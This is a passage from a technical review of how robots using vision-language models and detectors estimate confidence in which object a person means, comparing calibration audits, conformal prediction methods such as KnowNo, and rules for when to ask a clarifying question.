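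The result in B also depends on looking only one question ahead. Two yes/no questions that each split the cups two and two would identify the referent with a total penalty of 0.4R, leaving 0.6R, which is better than acting without asking. *MIGU* allows only one round so that the robot can respond in real time.

The 90% cut also makes the robot act without asking whenever one candidate has a confidence of 0.9 or more, however harmful a mistake would be, because no other candidate remains to ask about. With L = 4R and c = 0.2R, the cost rule would still have the robot ask a fully informative question at a confidence of 0.92.

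### How well MIGU's rule worked

Before asking any questions, *MIGU* picked the right target in 83% of 100 real scenes and had it among its top two in 95%. Asking which of the top two is right could therefore raise accuracy to 95% at most, even if every answer were correct.

The asking rule itself had only a small test, in which a wheeled humanoid robot attempted eight tasks three times each. It planned successfully in 20 of 24 trials (83.3%) without clarification and 22 of 24 (91.7%) with it. That difference could easily be chance, and the figures cover only planning, not execution. In one task, several bottles fitted the instruction, and the two leading candidates scored 0.54 and 0.41. The robot asked, which was worthwhile by the formula above if the cost of asking was below about 0.4R.

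The rule also relies on uncalibrated probabilities. *MIGU* treats the vision-language model's confidences as a rough guide to which candidates are more likely, on the grounds that calibrating them would take a huge dataset. But the rule compares those numbers directly with the penalty for asking a question. If the true probabilities for two cups are 0.6 and 0.4 but the model gives 0.85 and 0.15, the system acts when it should ask.

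The system's average NLL of 1.17 is a sign of this problem. With ten candidates and a mean top probability of 0.83, fully accurate probabilities would have given an average NLL of at most 0.83. So the true target must sometimes have received a very low probability, either because the model was overconfident in another candidate or because it missed the target altogether.

### Fitting the threshold to an error rate

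Some developers can't put a number on L or c. Geifman and El-Yaniv give an autopilot as an example of a system for which these values are hard to set. They instead choose an acceptable error rate and find the lowest threshold that meets it.

The method needs a set of labelled examples that the model did not train on. It sorts these by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. If the error rate among examples above the threshold is safely within the target, it tries a lower threshold, and if not, a higher one. Each try halves the range, so 500 examples take nine tries.

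"Safely" has an exact meaning here. If the model made e errors on the n examples above the threshold, the method finds the error rate b that solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵉ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

The left side is the chance of seeing e or fewer errors if the true error rate were b, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples from n. If δ is 0.05, a true error rate above b would produce e or fewer errors less than 5% of the time. With no errors, the equation becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, and it takes 59 examples to show that the error rate is below 5%. Trying nine thresholds gives nine chances of being misled, so the method divides δ by nine, and 102 examples are needed instead of 59.

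Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on image classifiers with δ at 0.001. On images in ten classes, with a target error rate of 1%, the error rate on new images was 0.92% at 79% coverage. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, one network met a 5% target at 43% coverage and a 10% target at 60%. The error rate on new images stayed within the computed bound in every test. The error rate of Zakrzewski and colleagues' grounding model was far above both ImageNet targets even at 18% coverage.

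A target error rate is an average over everything the robot acts on, so a low error rate on easy requests can offset a high one on hard requests. In the invented test of 100 requests near the start, a threshold of 0.5 gave an error rate of 31%. Someone willing to accept 35% might choose that threshold, even though 30 of the 80 requests the robot would act on come from a group where the model is right only half the time. Under the cost rule with L = 0 and c = 0.2R, the robot would ask about all 30.

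### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction applies a threshold to every candidate's probability, not just the highest. The candidates that pass form a prediction set, and the method chooses the threshold so that this set contains the right answer at a target rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a rule for asking, named KnowNo. The robot acts if the set has one member and asks for help if it has more.

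KnowNo chooses among actions, which often amounts to choosing among objects. In the paper's example, a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model generates four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The system labels the five options with letters in random order and prompts the model to pick the correct one. The model's probabilities for the five letters serve as the distribution.

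To find the threshold, a developer needs labelled requests. Suppose there are nine, and the model gave the right option these probabilities:

0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52, 0.40, 0.21, 0.09

The calibration score for each request is one minus this probability, so a higher score means the model did worse. Here the scores range from 0.08 to 0.91. For a target rate of 1 − ε with N labelled requests, the threshold is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest. For a target of 80%, that is position 8, where the score is 0.79. The prediction set for a new request then includes every option with a score of at most 0.79, which means a probability of at least 0.21.

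This works because, if the new request comes from the same source as the nine old ones, the score of its right option is equally likely to rank anywhere from lowest to highest among the ten scores. It therefore has an eight in ten chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest old score, in which case the right option is in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

In the bowl example, the threshold was also 0.21. Putting the plastic bowl in the microwave scored 0.44 and putting the metal one in scored 0.41, so both were included in the set. Throwing a bowl into the recycling bin (0.08) or the landfill bin (0.03) scored below the threshold. Because the set contained two options, the robot asked which bowl the person meant.

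At this threshold the robot would make the same decisions as under the yes/no rule. It would ask about A, where 0.50 and 0.48 both pass, and act on B, where only the leading cup passes. Provided the top option passes, both rules ask when the second-highest probability is above a fixed value. The yes/no rule bases that value on the penalty for asking a question, while this threshold is based on the model's record on labelled requests.

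### KnowNo's experiments

Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 labelled scenarios. With a set of that size, calibrating to 85% achieves 85% only on average across possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can give less. To be 99% confident that their own set would reach 85%, they had to calibrate to about 89%.

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls according to instructions that were vague in one of three ways. KnowNo came closer overall to the 85% target than the alternatives. It asked for help on 18% of requests when the name of an object or colour was vague, 69% when a position was vague, such as "next to", and 79% when a number was vague, such as "a few".

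KnowNo was compared mainly with a simpler method that adds options to a set in order of probability until their total passes a chosen level, much as *MIGU* does with its 90% cut. In a real office kitchen, with both methods tuned to plan correctly 87% of the time, KnowNo asked for help on 67% of tasks and the simpler method on 81%. In a multi-step toy food sorting task, KnowNo asked at 58% of steps and the simpler method at 72%. KnowNo treats such a sequence as a single example and scores it by the lowest probability given to any correct step.

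These savings are relative to another method that asks a lot. Without any help, the kitchen robot had the right plan 62% of the time. Suppose it had asked an open question on a random 67% of tasks, always received the right answer, and acted alone on the rest. It would have had the right plan 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.62 = 87% of the time, the same as KnowNo. The comparison slightly favours random questions, because an open question lets the person name any action, while KnowNo offers only the options in the set. Still, it suggests that KnowNo's improvement in the kitchen came mostly from how often it asked rather than which tasks it asked about.

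With a worse model, the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which was strongly biased towards the letters D and E over A and B, the rate of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the robot had to ask for help on 86% of tasks.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes the same problem with overconfident vision-language models. When a model is confidently wrong on some calibration requests, it gives the right option a probability near zero. This lowers the threshold until unlikely options also pass, and the robot asks when it doesn't need to. To fix this, the paper has the model first list what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then judge the options under each one. The method used 80 calibration scenarios and a target of 85%. On 20 ambiguous instructions about which bin to put a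 cup in, the robot succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 50% for an earlier system that neither calibrated its probabilities nor asked. The difference is only three instructions, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of calibration from the effect of being able to ask.

### Finding a room from a description

*Seeing with Partial Certainty* (Xu, Kamat and Menassa, 2025) applied conformal prediction to a task closer to grounding, in which a robot has to find the room a description refers to. The method, SwPC, compares the description with an overhead view of each room, using a version of CLIP that accepts longer texts. The robot asks for help if the prediction set contains more than one room.

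The test of SwPC covered 1,504 rooms across 43 scenes, each a single floor with about 35 rooms on average. Always choosing the best match without asking found the right room about 12% of the time. When SwPC asked on 15% of descriptions, the success rate was 31%. A multimodal language model that wrote out its own list of possible rooms reached about 19% at the same rate of asking. Asking on a random 15% of descriptions would have given about 25%, assuming perfect answers, so the probabilities helped a little here in choosing when to ask.

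SwPC's sets included the right room 53% of the time when they held 13% of the rooms on average, or four to five in a typical scene. A person would still have to pick the right room from the set. A language model wrote the descriptions used for both calibration and testing. This makes the calibration and test data alike, as the method requires, but people may describe their rooms quite differently.

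### What the guarantee covers

The conformal guarantee covers the average success rate over all requests. A robot with a target of 85% could meet it by succeeding on 95% of clear requests and 62% of ambiguous ones, if about 70% of its requests were clear. The robot can fail on half of the requests like B without breaking the guarantee, as long as it succeeds on enough others.

The guarantee also doesn't make the robot ask whenever an instruction is ambiguous. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a person asked for "the soda" to go in "the drawer" when there were two sodas and two drawers. KnowNo's set contained only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot didn't ask. The person did want that option, but Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers. Yuan and colleagues guard against such guesses by calibrating on the least probable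 acceptable option, so that the set includes every acceptable option at the target rate.

Under the guarantee, a request also counts as a success when the person's answer settles it. The guarantee therefore doesn't limit the error rate among requests the robot handles alone, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv's method does. In the kitchen, KnowNo acted alone on 33% of tasks and had the wrong plan on 13% of all tasks. If all of those wrong plans were for tasks it did alone, it was wrong on 39% of those tasks.

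Ren and colleagues make three assumptions to get from a set that contains the right option to a finished task: people always answer correctly, the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly, and the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. The last assumption often failed in the kitchen, where the robot had the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks.

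The counting argument depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration requests and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Requests drawn at random from one fixed source are exchangeable. If a robot is calibrated in an office kitchen and then moved to a family home, the new requests are no longer exchangeable with the calibration requests, and its success rate may fall below the target without the method detecting the drop.

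## Is the softmax over candidate objects calibrated on familiar data?

Familiar data here means new scenes and phrases of the same kind as the training data. For 3D scenes, the most direct evidence comes from Zakrzewski and colleagues, who audited a model on the full validation set of ScanRefer, a standard benchmark. ScanRefer has 51,583 written descriptions of 11,046 objects in 800 scanned indoor scenes, according to *Where to Look Matters* (2026). The validation set has 9,508 descriptions from 141 scenes.

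The audited model, a GeoClassifier, reads the description with a small language model and chooses among the benchmark's labelled (ground-truth) boxes. The described object is therefore always among the candidates, and detector errors do not affect the results.

### One chair or several

ScanRefer sorts its descriptions into two groups. In the Unique group, the described object is the only one of its class in the scene, so a model that can recognize the class, such as a sofa, will find the right object. In the Multiple group, the scene has at least one more object of the same class, and the model has to use words such as "by the window" to tell them apart. The Multiple group makes up 81% of the validation set.

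The softmax had an ECE of 0.068 on Unique requests and 0.102 on Multiple ones. Zakrzewski and colleagues recalculated this difference on 1,000 random resamples of the 141 scenes to see how much it depended on the particular rooms. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.002 to 0.055, so the softmax may be no worse calibrated on Multiple requests than on Unique ones.

But ECE doesn't measure the direction of the errors. On Unique requests, the mean top probability was 0.771 and the accuracy 0.837, so the model was underconfident by 0.066. On Multiple requests, the figures were 0.480 and 0.377, so it was overconfident by 0.103. These average gaps are almost equal to the ECEs, so the model must have been underconfident in nearly every confidence bin on Unique requests and overconfident in nearly every bin on Multiple requests.

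A single temperature can't correct both errors. Raising it would help on Multiple requests but make the model more underconfident on Unique ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. Zakrzewski and colleagues did not fit a temperature to the softmax. Over all 9,508 requests, the mean top probability was about 0.53 and the accuracy 0.46, so a temperature fitted to the whole set would probably soften the softmax, which would worsen calibration on Unique requests.

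The next table splits the results by the number of objects of the referent's class in the room. The gap is confidence minus accuracy.

| Objects of the class | Mean top probability | Accuracy | Gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Unique) | 0.771 | 0.837 | −0.066 | 0.068 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.505 | +0.117 | 0.119 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.487 | +0.121 | 0.149 |
| 4 or more | 0.428 | 0.332 | +0.096 | 0.096 |

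The model goes from underconfident to overconfident when a second object of the class is present, because accuracy drops by 33 percentage points while the top probability drops by only 15. With two such objects, the accuracy of 0.505 is about what the model would get by always recognizing the class and then picking one of the two at random. More objects lower both accuracy and confidence, but the gap between them changes little.

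### Errors among the most confident choices

On the most confident 18.4% of Multiple requests, the top probability was always at least about 0.82, but 29.4% of the choices were wrong. The model was therefore overconfident on these requests by at least 11 percentage points. Under the cost rule with a threshold of 0.8, this overconfidence would lead a robot to act on every one of them and earn 0.71R on average, when asking would have earned 0.80R.

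The softmax ranks choices moderately well. Its AUROC was 0.843 on Unique requests and 0.747 on Multiple ones. Zakrzewski and colleagues also report the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages the error rate over all levels of coverage. It was 0.43 on Multiple requests. With this model's accuracy, a random ranking would give 0.62 and a perfect one 0.26, so the softmax got about half of the possible improvement over random.

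On Multiple requests, the model picked the wrong object of the right class, such as the wrong chair, 45.6% of the time and an object of a different class 16.7% of the time. On Unique requests, it picked an object of a different class 14.9% of the time. The model therefore recognized the class about equally well in both groups, and nearly all the extra errors on Multiple requests came from choosing the wrong object of the right class. In 96% of all errors, the chosen box had almost no overlap with the referent's box, so a robot would have gone to a clearly different place.

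A question such as "which chair?" could prevent confusion between similar objects. The softmax is thus overconfident on the requests where a question would be most useful.

### Agreement between checkpoints

Without access to a model's softmax values, developers often use agreement between checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training) instead. The earlier comparison of the two scores covered only how they ranked Multiple requests. The table below adds their calibration and results for Unique requests. The GeoClassifier had ten checkpoints, and agreement is the share of the other nine that made the same choice as the final one.

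| Confidence score | Requests | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Unique | 0.771 | 0.837 | 0.068 | 0.843 |
| Softmax | Multiple | 0.480 | 0.377 | 0.102 | 0.747 |
| Agreement | Unique | 0.873 | 0.837 | 0.041 | 0.868 |
| Agreement | Multiple | 0.643 | 0.377 | 0.272 | 0.709 |

Agreement did slightly better than the softmax on Unique requests, but much worse on Multiple ones, where it was overconfident by 27 percentage points. The 35% error rate given earlier was for requests on which all ten checkpoints agreed. Agreement was probably overconfident because the checkpoints came from a single training run. If the model learned early to prefer the wrong chair for a certain kind of description, later checkpoints could repeat the mistake, and their agreement would add little evidence that the choice was right. Choosing the object by a vote of all ten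 checkpoints, with the winner's share of the votes as confidence, gave an even higher ECE on Multiple requests, 0.318.

A developer who relies on agreement can also misjudge the model itself. With agreement as the confidence measure, the ECE rises by 0.231 from Unique to Multiple requests, so calibration seems to get much worse when a scene has several similar objects. With the softmax, the ECE rises by only 0.034. Two other versions of the GeoClassifier gave similar results, with rises of 0.159 and 0.169 for agreement and slight falls for the softmax. Each of those versions had only four checkpoints, so agreement could take just four values and the figures are rough.

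### Correcting the two groups together

Zakrzewski and colleagues tried to recalibrate the agreement score with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts a score into a probability of being right. They fitted the curve on some scenes and tested it on others. A single curve for all requests reduced the ECE on Multiple requests from 0.272 to 0.068, but raised it on Unique requests from 0.041 to 0.222. Four in five requests are Multiple, so the curve mostly reflected their low accuracy and also lowered confidence on Unique requests, where high agreement had usually been justified.

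Fitting a separate curve to each group lowered the ECE to 0.030 on Unique requests and 0.023 on Multiple ones. A developer who checked only the overall ECE might miss the harm done by the single curve, because underconfident predictions on Unique requests and overconfident predictions on Multiple ones can fall in the same bin and cancel out.

The audit tested these corrections on agreement, not on the softmax. The softmax would probably benefit from separate corrections too, since its errors also go in opposite directions. But the benchmark provides the group each request belongs to, whereas a robot would have to work it out by counting the chairs with its own detector. If it missed the second chair, it would apply the Unique correction and raise its confidence when it should lower it.

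*Language as a Sensor* (2026) found a similar problem with models that estimate a position in a 3D scene from a description. It compared each model's actual errors with those implied by its stated uncertainty, using a measure that should lie between 2 and 4. Lower values mean the model is underconfident. On ambiguous descriptions, rescaling a language model's stated uncertainty by a single factor lowered the measure to between 0.1 and 0.6. The errors varied too much between descriptions for a single factor to work.

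### How far the audit's results extend

Zakrzewski and colleagues repeated the audit on Nr3D, a benchmark whose descriptions come from a game in which two players refer to objects. Each of its 8,584 validation requests has at least one distractor of the referent's class. The softmax ECE was 0.177 with exactly two objects of that class and 0.195 with three or more, both well above the ScanRefer figures. The model chose the wrong object 70% of the time, and in 65% of those errors it chose another object of the referent's class.

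The audit does not give the mean confidence on Nr3D, but the model was almost certainly overconfident. If it were consistently underconfident, an ECE that large would require a mean top probability of about 0.11, far below the 0.43 it gave in the most crowded ScanRefer rooms. It is unclear whether Zakrzewski and colleagues retrained the model on Nr3D. If they did not, part of the higher ECE may come from unfamiliar descriptions.

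The GeoClassifier is also not a strong model. It scored 38% on ScanRefer's Multiple requests, while *Multiple Consistent 2D-3D Mappings for Robust Zero-Shot 3D Visual Grounding* (2026) reports 52% for another system, MCLN. MCLN had to predict the box, whereas the GeoClassifier was given the correct boxes and only had to choose among them. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because MCLN's box counted as right if its overlap with the referent's box was above 25%. A more accurate model would make fewer errors among its confident choices, but it could be better or worse calibrated.

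The audit tested only one family of models and gave them all ground-truth boxes. A real detector would sometimes miss the referent, so the models' expected calibration errors would probably be higher on a robot.

### CLIP's scale factor

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. The model learned its scale factor during training, starting from about 14, and they capped it at 100 because higher values made training unstable. *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (Levine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) gives 100 as the standard value for using CLIP.

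Suppose CLIP's similarity score for the phrase "the cup by the sink" is 0.27 with a crop of the white cup and 0.25 with a crop of the blue cup. At a scale of 100, the logits are 27 and 25, and the softmax gives 0.88 and 0.12. At the starting scale of 14, the softmax gives 0.57 and 0.43. A robot with a threshold of 0.65 would act in the first case and ask in the second, although the similarity scores are the same in both.

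CLIP learned its scaling factor while matching each picture to one of 32,768 captions, and vice versa. Most of the wrong answers in such a batch would be unrelated to the right one. Choosing between four cups involves far fewer candidates, but they are much more alike, so a factor that suits CLIP's training task may not suit this one.

### CLIP's calibration on whole pictures

Most measurements of CLIP's calibration come from image classification, where the model chooses the class name that best fits a whole picture. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) compared 180 image classifiers and found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy on ImageNet. Across models, the type of network seemed to matter more for calibration than its size or the amount of training data. For one type, the expected calibration error (ECE) after temperature scaling stayed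 at about 0.018 when the number of pre-training images increased 300-fold.

Minderer and colleagues also asked whether a system that can decline to answer should use a more accurate model or a better calibrated one. They compared two models, one with 8 points higher accuracy and the other with a 0.9-point lower ECE. The more accurate model had a lower total penalty for mistakes and refusals, as long as the system declined no more than about 70% of cases. The same held for the other types of network they studied. This suggests that a small improvement in calibration is probably not worth a large loss of accuracy for a robot that asks questions.

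Later studies found that CLIP's calibration depends on the version. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that versions trained on the public dataset LAION-80M were clearly worse calibrated than standard classifiers. The good results in the earlier comparison came mainly from versions trained on OpenAI's data.

Levine and colleagues measured the ECE of nine CLIP models, averaged over three image datasets. Seven were vision transformers trained on 400 million or 2 billion images, and their ECEs ranged from 3.2% to 6.7%. The other two used ResNet-50, an older type of network, and were trained on about 12 million and 15 million images. Both had an ECE of nearly 27%, but the network and the amount of data both differed, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Three of the transformer designs were trained on both the 400-million-image and the 2-billion-image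 datasets, and each had a lower ECE with the larger one. Minderer and colleagues, by contrast, found that more data made no consistent difference, although their result came from a different type of model.

Levine and colleagues found that the best temperature varied little across the prompts and datasets they tested, even though the number of classes ranged from 10 to 1,000. It was about 1.55 for one model and about 1.35 for another. Both values are above 1, so the models were overconfident at the standard scale. At a temperature of 1.55, the white cup's probability would fall from 0.88 to 0.78. A temperature fitted once on ImageNet reduced average ECE on the three other datasets to between 1.4% and 3.1% for the transformers and between 6% and 8% for the ResNets.

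This consistency may not extend to other contrastive scorers. *Language as a Label* (2025), a small study of body-posture recognition, found that a single temperature worked less well for SigLIP. SigLIP learns from a separate yes-or-no score for each image-caption pair, so its training doesn't score candidates against each other.

Adapting CLIP to a particular task can also spoil its calibration. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that versions with prompts tuned on labelled examples were underconfident on the classes used for tuning and overconfident on new ones. A single temperature would fail here for the same reason as on ScanRefer.

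Other methods adjust CLIP while it is in use, without labels. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on a set of difficult photographs. One left the model's choice unchanged on 83% of the pictures but raised its mean confidence on them by 13 percentage points. Accuracy on those pictures therefore stayed the same, and the ECE rose by 10.5 points.

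None of these studies had CLIP choose between crops of similar objects in one scene. The GeoClassifier became overconfident once a room contained a second object of the same class, so the ECEs from these studies may underestimate CLIP's calibration error in grounding.

### Detector scores

Calibration means something different for detectors, because each box has its own score. As *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) explains, testers group the boxes by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its boxes that match a labelled object. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (Küppers, 2023) used measures of this kind and concluded that common detectors tend to be miscalibrated about both what an object is and where it is.

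Some papers use "calibration" to mean something else. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) calibrates a detector by trying a range of cut-offs and keeping the one that gives the best detection results, which was 0.15 or 0.2 depending on the detector. This determines which boxes to keep, but it does not turn their scores into probabilities.

*Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (Soon and Hsieh, 2026) tested three detectors that accept free-form phrases, including Grounding DINO and OWL-ViT. All three gave higher scores to larger objects. Grounding DINO's mean score was 0.18 for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels and 0.52 for those larger than 96 by 96.

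The score also depended on the phrase. When Soon and Hsieh kept the image and the box the same but replaced a specific phrase, such as "a dog", with "an object", the mean score fell from 0.40 to 0.19. The box was just as accurate, so the two scores can't both be the probability that it is in the right place. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), a study of plant detection, notes that the same object can score 0.78 with one prompt and 0.15 with another.

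Soon and Hsieh found that the scores were too low overall. In their reliability diagram, the average gap between score and accuracy was 0.38 for small objects and 0.21 for large ones, but the ECEs were almost equal, at 0.10 and 0.11. Both sets of figures can be right only if the average gap gives every score level the same weight, including levels with very few boxes. Most small-object boxes were therefore much closer to calibrated than the 0.38 gap suggests, and it is doubtful that small objects are worse calibrated overall.

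Soon and Hsieh also tried a correction that raises the scores of smaller objects. It cut the ECE for small objects from 0.10 to 0.05 and put more of them among the ten highest-scoring boxes. But it also moved more false detections up the ranking, and average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, fell from 0.50 to 0.48.

A detector's scores estimate how likely each box is to contain the named kind of object, so even perfectly calibrated scores would not give the probability that a box holds the one the speaker means. Suppose a robot hears "the cup" and sees one cup close by and another across the room. If the cups get Grounding DINO's average scores for large and small objects, 0.52 and 0.18, dividing each score by their sum gives 0.74 and 0.26. With a threshold of 0.65, the robot would fetch the nearer cup without asking, although nothing in the request favours it.

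Missing labels also distort these measurements. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people re-label 5,000 images from COCO, the source of most of Soon and Hsieh's test images. The number of labelled objects rose by 40%, partly because the new labels included individual objects that COCO had labelled as a group. Most of the added objects were small, partly hidden or crowded together. A correct detection of an unlabelled cup counts as an error, so measured accuracy is too low. The detectors that Soon and Hsieh found underconfident may therefore be even more underconfident than they appear, and a detector that seems overconfident on COCO may seem so partly because of the missing labels.

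## Are models that name an object in text better calibrated?

A large vision-language model that replies with an object's number also uses a softmax, but over its whole vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 tokens (words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks). To get a confidence for each object, a developer has to pick out the tokens that name objects and rescale their probabilities.

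### From tokens to candidates

Suppose the four cups in the kitchen carry the numbers 1 to 4. For its next token, the model gives 0.50 to "1", 0.04 to "1" with a space in front, 0.30 to "2", 0.02 to "3" and 0.01 to "4". The remaining 0.13 goes to tokens that don't name a cup. Both forms of "1" mean the same cup, so the developer adds them to get 0.54. The four cups then have 0.87 between them, and dividing by that total gives 0.62, 0.34, 0.02 and 0.01. In general, for candidate k,

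pₖ = (total probability of tokens that name k) / (total probability of tokens that name any candidate)

The rescaling discards the 0.13, which may include the probability of the first words of replies such as "Which cup?". If the cup numbers totaled only 0.087, in the same proportions, the rescaled probabilities would be identical, so the total is worth checking before rescaling.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) applies this method to GPT-4.1 in a puzzle game. A person sees a target pattern of four pieces and describes them one by one, and the model picks each from 24 similar-looking pieces. It writes an action such as "PLACE piece #13 at (1,2)", and the researchers read the probabilities at the position of the piece number. The model has already written "PLACE" by then, so these probabilities don't show whether it was close to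 asking a question instead.

The interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens, so at least four pieces were always missing. Poelitz and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the pieces that did appear. The omission has little effect if the missing pieces have tiny probabilities, but it has a larger effect when a high temperature raises small probabilities.

### Longer identifiers, reasoning and hidden probabilities

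Some models split a number into several tokens. If a model writes 13 as "1" and then "3", its first token doesn't distinguish piece 1 from pieces 10 to 19. Suppose it gives 0.7 to "1" and then 0.9 to "3". The probability of piece 13 is the product, 0.63, but a developer who read only one token would get 0.7 or 0.9. Some researchers use the geometric mean, here 0.79, so that longer answers don't score lower just for their length. However, geometric means for different pieces don't sum to one.

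The interface also shows second-digit probabilities only for the first digit the model wrote. If the model wrote 13, the probabilities of pieces 20 to 23 are lumped together under "2". A developer can avoid this by scoring every identifier separately or by using labels that take one token each, as Ren and colleagues did with letters.

Reasoning before the answer causes a different problem. Suppose the model's reasoning leads to cup 1 in 60% of runs and to cup 2 in the other 40%, and the model then writes that cup's number with a probability of 0.99. Any single run shows a confidence of 0.99 because the uncertainty is in the earlier words, and only repeated runs reveal the 60–40 split. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) ranked the tokens in models' answers by how closely they were tied to the image. The uncertainty of the top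 half separated right answers from wrong ones better than that of the bottom half.

A text-only test provides weak evidence of this problem. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions by giving the number of one of four options. GPT-4o and Qwen 80B were limited to a few tokens and were best calibrated at temperatures of 4.1 and 4.9, respectively. DeepSeek tended to write at length despite instructions to give only a number, and needed a temperature of 29.3. The models differ in other ways too, so the extra text may not be the cause.

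Some interfaces return no probabilities. Poelitz and colleagues could read them for GPT-4.1 but not for the newer GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When probabilities are unavailable, a developer can run the model many times and count its choices, or ask it to write out a probability for every candidate. These written probabilities are called an elicited belief. The puzzle study elicited them in a separate request that contained the same conversation and images but asked for no action or explanation, so the piece with the highest probability could differ from the piece the model placed.

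### Three confidence scores for the same placements

Poelitz and colleagues compared three scores on 554 placements by GPT-4.1, of which 296 (53%) were right. Each score is the probability given to the piece the model placed.

| Confidence score | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 0.973 | 0.442 | 0.644 | 0.439 |
| Token probability at T = 16.5 | 0.531 | 0.157 | 0.623 | 0.271 |
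| Elicited belief | 0.547 | 0.152 | 0.648 | 0.253 |

The raw probabilities are far too high. Their mean is 0.973, so at most 14% of placements can have had a confidence below 0.8. A robot that asked for help whenever its confidence was below 0.8 would therefore have acted on at least 86% of placements without asking. At least 38% of those would have been wrong, even if every placement it questioned had been a mistake.

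Temperature scaling removes most of the overconfidence, but only at an extreme temperature of 16.5, which reduces a gap of 10 logits from odds of 22,000 to 1 to odds of 1.8 to 1. Before scaling, Poelitz and colleagues gave every piece missing from the top 20 tokens the same low score, which probably affects the result a lot. At this temperature, a piece with 23 equal rivals has a probability of 0.53 only if it leads each of them by about 54 logits. The scaled confidence also depends on how many pieces were among the top 20 tokens, so scaling changes how the placements rank by confidence.

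The elicited belief has about the same ECE as the scaled probabilities and needs no labelled examples. Its mean confidence almost equals the accuracy, but its ECE is 0.15, so the confidence must be too high on some placements and too low on others. Its AUROC shows no clear improvement over that of the raw probabilities, because the differences in AUROC among all three scores are small enough to be chance. Asking the model for a belief improves calibration but hardly helps a robot decide which placements to question.

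This ranking is of little use, judging by the Brier score. Giving every placement a confidence of 0.534, the overall accuracy, would have scored 0.249, slightly better than the elicited belief. The belief's AUROC also fell to 0.5, no better than chance, on 228 harder turns that Poelitz and colleagues selected for a separate study with people. GPT-4.1 was right on only 36% of those turns.

The GeoClassifier had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC on ScanRefer's Multiple requests than any of these three scores. The scenes and tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, but these results give no reason to think that naming an object in text improves calibration.

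### Token probability against stated confidence

Other studies have found larger differences between how well token probabilities and stated confidence rank correct answers above wrong ones. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, gave the small open model Qwen2-VL-2B 100 photographs of food, each with four possible names, and repeated the test on degraded versions. The model's stated confidence was nearly 0.9 whether it was right or wrong, and its AUROC was mostly near 0.5. The average probability of the tokens in the model's answer usually had an AUROC above 0.9, except in severe low light.

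Most of these figures rest on very few errors. On the original photographs, the model made one mistake in 100, so the AUROC of 0.92 depends on where that one answer ranked. The test with the strongest glare is more informative because the model made 13 mistakes. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.91 there and stated confidence 0.69, with 95% intervals that just overlap. Ferdous also picked the distractor names at random from 100 other foods, so most were probably easy to rule out. Token probabilities may rank errors less well when the distractors closely resemble the referent, as in the puzzle.

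In the text-only test by Kumaran and colleagues, the AUROC of token probabilities was between 0.83 and 0.90 for three models and 0.62 for a fourth, Gemma 3 27B. Stated confidence ranked answers less well in all four, but it helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers controlled for token probability.

Part of the disagreement between studies may come from where researchers read the token probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five language models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probability. The average AUROC for token probability was 0.568 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. Stated confidence scored 0.702, so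 which measure did better depended on the preceding text. A developer should therefore read an identifier's probability at the point where the model wrote it, as Poelitz and colleagues did.

### Points, boxes and marked regions

Vision-language models can be underconfident as well as overconfident. Zhang and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for Molmo, which points at objects, and for Qwen2.5-VL, which either drew boxes or chose among marked regions. Before correction, Molmo and the box-drawing version of Qwen2.5-VL were mostly overconfident, with high confidence in most predictions but much lower accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL was generally underconfident when it chose among marked regions.

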